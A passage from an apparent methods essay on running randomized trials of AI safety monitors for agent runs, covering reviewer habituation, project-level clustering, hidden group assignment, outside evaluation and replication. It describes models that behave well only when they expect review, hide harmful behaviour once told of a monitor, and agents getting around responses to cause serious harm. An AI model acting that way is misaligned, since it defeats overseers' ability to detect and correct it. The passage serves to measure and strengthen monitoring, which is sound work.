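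A better check would use less severe harms that are common enough to count. Across several trials, the developer could see whether responses that reduced unauthorised attempts also reduced harms such as accidental deletion of files. The same may not be true of the most dangerous runs, because an agent determined to cause serious harm might be the most likely to get around the response.

### Reviewers and runs that affect one another

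A reviewer who sees a score for half of the cases may behave differently from one who sees it for all of them. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model several ways this could happen. People who like to treat cases consistently may ignore a score they see only sometimes, which would make a useful score look ineffective. But people also stop responding when there are too many alerts, so a trial that hides half of them could make the monitor look better than it would be after a full launch.

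These are models rather than observations of judges. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) notes that Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers in Dane County and found no evidence of them, though the test may have been too weak to detect them. The paper also reviews 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and finds that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the assistance.

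They propose assigning reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always see the score, some never do, some start at staggered dates, and others stop at staggered dates. The program computes and records the score throughout, even when it is hidden. This separates the immediate effect of a score from the effect of getting used to it:

full effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of harmful runs without a monitor's score, 70% when they first see the score, and 65% after months of relying on it. The immediate effect is 10 percentage points, the habituation effect is −5, and the full effect is 5. If the same reviewers catch only 55% once the score is removed, they have also lost some of their own skill. A developer would want to know that before relying on a monitor that might fail.

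Agents can also affect one another, for example by working on the same files. If a reviewer stops one agent, another may pick up the task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises choosing groups so that people in one don't affect people in the other, which makes sense for agents too. The developer could do this by assigning whole projects to each group. If each project has 100 flagged runs, and 1% of the variation in harm lies between projects, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01, which roughly doubles the number of runs needed. The trial would then need nearly 19,000 flagged runs per group, from about 190 projects.

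### Models that react to the trial

A model that can tell which group it is in may behave well only when it expects a review. To prevent this, the developer should run the monitor in both groups and keep the group assignment out of everything the model reads. Delays can also reveal the assignment. If a review takes 20 seconds, runs in the control group could pause for 20 seconds too, as long as the pause does no harm.

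Expecting to be monitored may itself prevent harm, but a trial that hides the assignment can miss this benefit. If every agent believes a reviewer might be watching, both groups will behave better, and the difference between them won't include that improvement. A separate trial could vary what the model's instructions say about monitoring to measure this effect. But the model might also hide its behaviour better when told about the monitor, so the developer would need to measure harm through something the model can't alter, such as server logs stored elsewhere.

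If the developer trains the model on flagged runs during the trial, what the model learns from one group will affect its behaviour in both. The model and the monitor should therefore stay fixed until the trial ends. If a serious flaw forces an update, the developer can analyse the runs from before and after the update separately, since each period still has its own randomly assigned groups.

### Access to the data and replication

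Developers hold the records and have an interest in the result. They can reduce this conflict of interest by giving an outside evaluator control of the assignment list and the main analysis. TASO did something similar for its trials at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam, which the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, evaluated independently. The Sheffield Hallam protocol is public.

Some details of a monitor need to stay secret because they would help people evade it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes store trial plans in a restricted archive and review the methods before data collection begins. The developer could then publish the number of runs and harms in each group without revealing how the monitor works. The developer could still leave out harmful runs, so the evaluator also needs enough access to check a random sample of the original records.

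The results of a single trial apply to one version of a model, one monitor and one mix of tasks. A replication should keep the definition of harm, the main outcome and the follow-up period the same while changing the model or the tasks. It should also repeat the random audit, since a monitor's recall may fall when a new model fails in new ways. Outside evaluators should relabel some of the outcomes themselves, because rerunning the developer's analysis would reproduce any mistakes in its labels.

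*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how to plan such a comparison for prepared tests. Its researchers fixed their hypotheses before collecting data, then tested six models on four safety benchmarks in four configurations. Each combination had enough runs to give them an 80% chance of detecting a drop in safety of about 5.8 percentage points. A trial of a monitor in daily use would need far more runs for each combination, because the effect in the example above is only a quarter of a percentage point.

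Evaluators should combine the estimates from all the replications and test whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Counting how many replications reach significance is a poor way to judge the monitor, because even if it works equally well everywhere and each of three trials has 80% power, all three will be significant only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). If the monitor seems to work on only one model out of eleven, as MAAPS seemed to work at only one university, evaluators should repeat the trial on that model before anyone tries to explain why.
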